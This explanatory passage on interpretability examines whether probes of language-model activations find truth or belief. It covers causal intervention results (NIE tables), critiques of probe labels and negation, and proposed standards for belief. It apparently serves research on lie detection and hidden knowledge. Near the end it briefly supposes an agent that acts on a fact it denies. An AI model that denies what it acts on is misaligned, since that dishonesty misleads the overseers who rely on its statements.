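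### Information that a model uses

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers test whether a direction affects the output by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this with Spanish-English translation statements. Their prompt contained two solved examples and then asked for TRUE or FALSE. While the model processed a false statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations around the end of the statement, at the locations they had identified by copying activations between prompts.

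Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) for turning false statements into true ones is

NIE = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An NIE of 0 means that the change had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true statements true. Marks and Tegmark ran the reverse test by subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements.

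Suppose D is normally −0.60 for false statements and 0.60 for true ones. If the change raises D for false statements to 0.42, the NIE is 1.02 / 1.20 = 0.85, and the model now favours TRUE. An NIE of 0.33 would raise D only to about −0.20, so the model would still favour FALSE. (These values of D are invented, but the two NIEs are among the actual results.)

| Model and training data for the probe | Mass-mean, false to true | Mass-mean, true to false | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false |
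|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, cities with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, cities with and without "not" | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, both number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The two types of probe classify the translations about equally well, but on the 13B model the mass-mean direction has a much larger effect. Marks and Tegmark attribute this difference to logistic regression tilting its direction to avoid interference from other features. The tilt can help separate the training statements while moving the probe's direction away from the one that represents truth.

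The size of the change may also contribute. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, it turned the average false training statement into the average true one. For a mass-mean probe, the change is the whole difference δ between the two averages. For logistic regression with weights w, it is

change = [(w · δ) / (w · w)] × w

This is only the part of δ that lies along w, so it is shorter than δ unless δ and w point the same way. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of a smaller push.

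Probes trained on both number comparisons show most clearly that a direction's accuracy at classifying truth can differ from its influence on the model's output. They were more than 95% accurate on the translations, but their directions had little effect on the 13B model. The direction for probable text, by contrast, strongly influenced the output but was a poor general truth classifier.

A high NIE is evidence that the model can use the information, not that the information is hidden. Under this experiment's prompt, the information affects the model's stated verdict, so it already reaches the output. The case for hidden knowledge would be stronger if a direction affected the output under one prompt and there were evidence that its information didn't reach the output under others.

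Li and colleagues came closer to showing hidden knowledge by changing activations while LLaMA-7B wrote its own answers. Shifting activations along a mass-mean direction raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 45.1%, while a random direction gave 32.3%. But when both methods could use 5% of the questions, few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, gave 49.5% truthful answers and the intervention gave 49.1%. Using both gave 53.5%, so the intervention added something, but most of the improvement was available without access to the activations.

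### Whether accurate decoding shows belief

Even a probe that finds accurate and influential information may not have found what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, tested non-linear supervised probes on LLaMA 30B and found that probes that did well on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones. Five of the six probes trained on ordinary statements scored below chance on negated statements about science and companies. The results were still poor when the training data contained the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic.

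Their deeper objection concerns the labels. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, which are mostly settled and uncontroversial. On such data, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". A probe could detect either of those properties instead of truth and still pass every available test. It might then misclassify the disputed or unknown statements for which people most want a probe.

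Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe's probabilities are not the model's degrees of belief. Training penalises the probe for poor probabilities, so it learns to turn whatever information it finds into good ones. A well-calibrated probe therefore doesn't show how confident the model is.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

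- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rephrasings of statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses it to decide what to output.

A margin measures only a difference in accuracy. The definition of knowledge in *Inside-Out* also requires little coherence, since it scores the ranking of answers about one fact. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing that Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that Paris is in France, which their test doesn't check.

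The failures on negation may have come from poor probes. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers. One reader of their post objected that middle layers usually work better, and another reported that layer 22 of 80 was best for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Marks and Tegmark got better transfer by using middle layers and training data that included negations, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports reasonable generalisation with limited supervision. These results largely answer the claim that probes can't cope with negation, but not the objection about labels. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements can't separate truth from common belief.

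One could also reply that no finite set of tests can rule out every property that coincides with truth, and that the same is true of measuring human beliefs. On this view, researchers need to rule out only the alternatives that would matter where they plan to use the probe. This is a good reply for familiar facts, but for disputed claims researchers still need to rule out that the probe tracks what is commonly believed. They could test this by training a probe on uncontroversial statements and applying it to popular misconceptions with balanced wording.

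The most fundamental reply is that belief may not require an internal representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require one. Decision theorists, for example, can infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside language models because they think the models' behaviour offers too little evidence, but the systems they describe only produce text and do no long-term planning. Their reason is weaker for the agents that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, which carry out long tasks with software tools. If an agent consistently acts on a fact that it denies, its actions are evidence that it believes the fact, whether or not a probe can find it.

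None of these arguments assumes that language models can't have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model may need to track truth to predict text well, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. They therefore reject the claim that a model can't track truth because it only predicts the next token, and they regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. On their account, a fact that a probe can decode but that never influences anything the model does would be a poor candidate for belief, however large the probe's margin.
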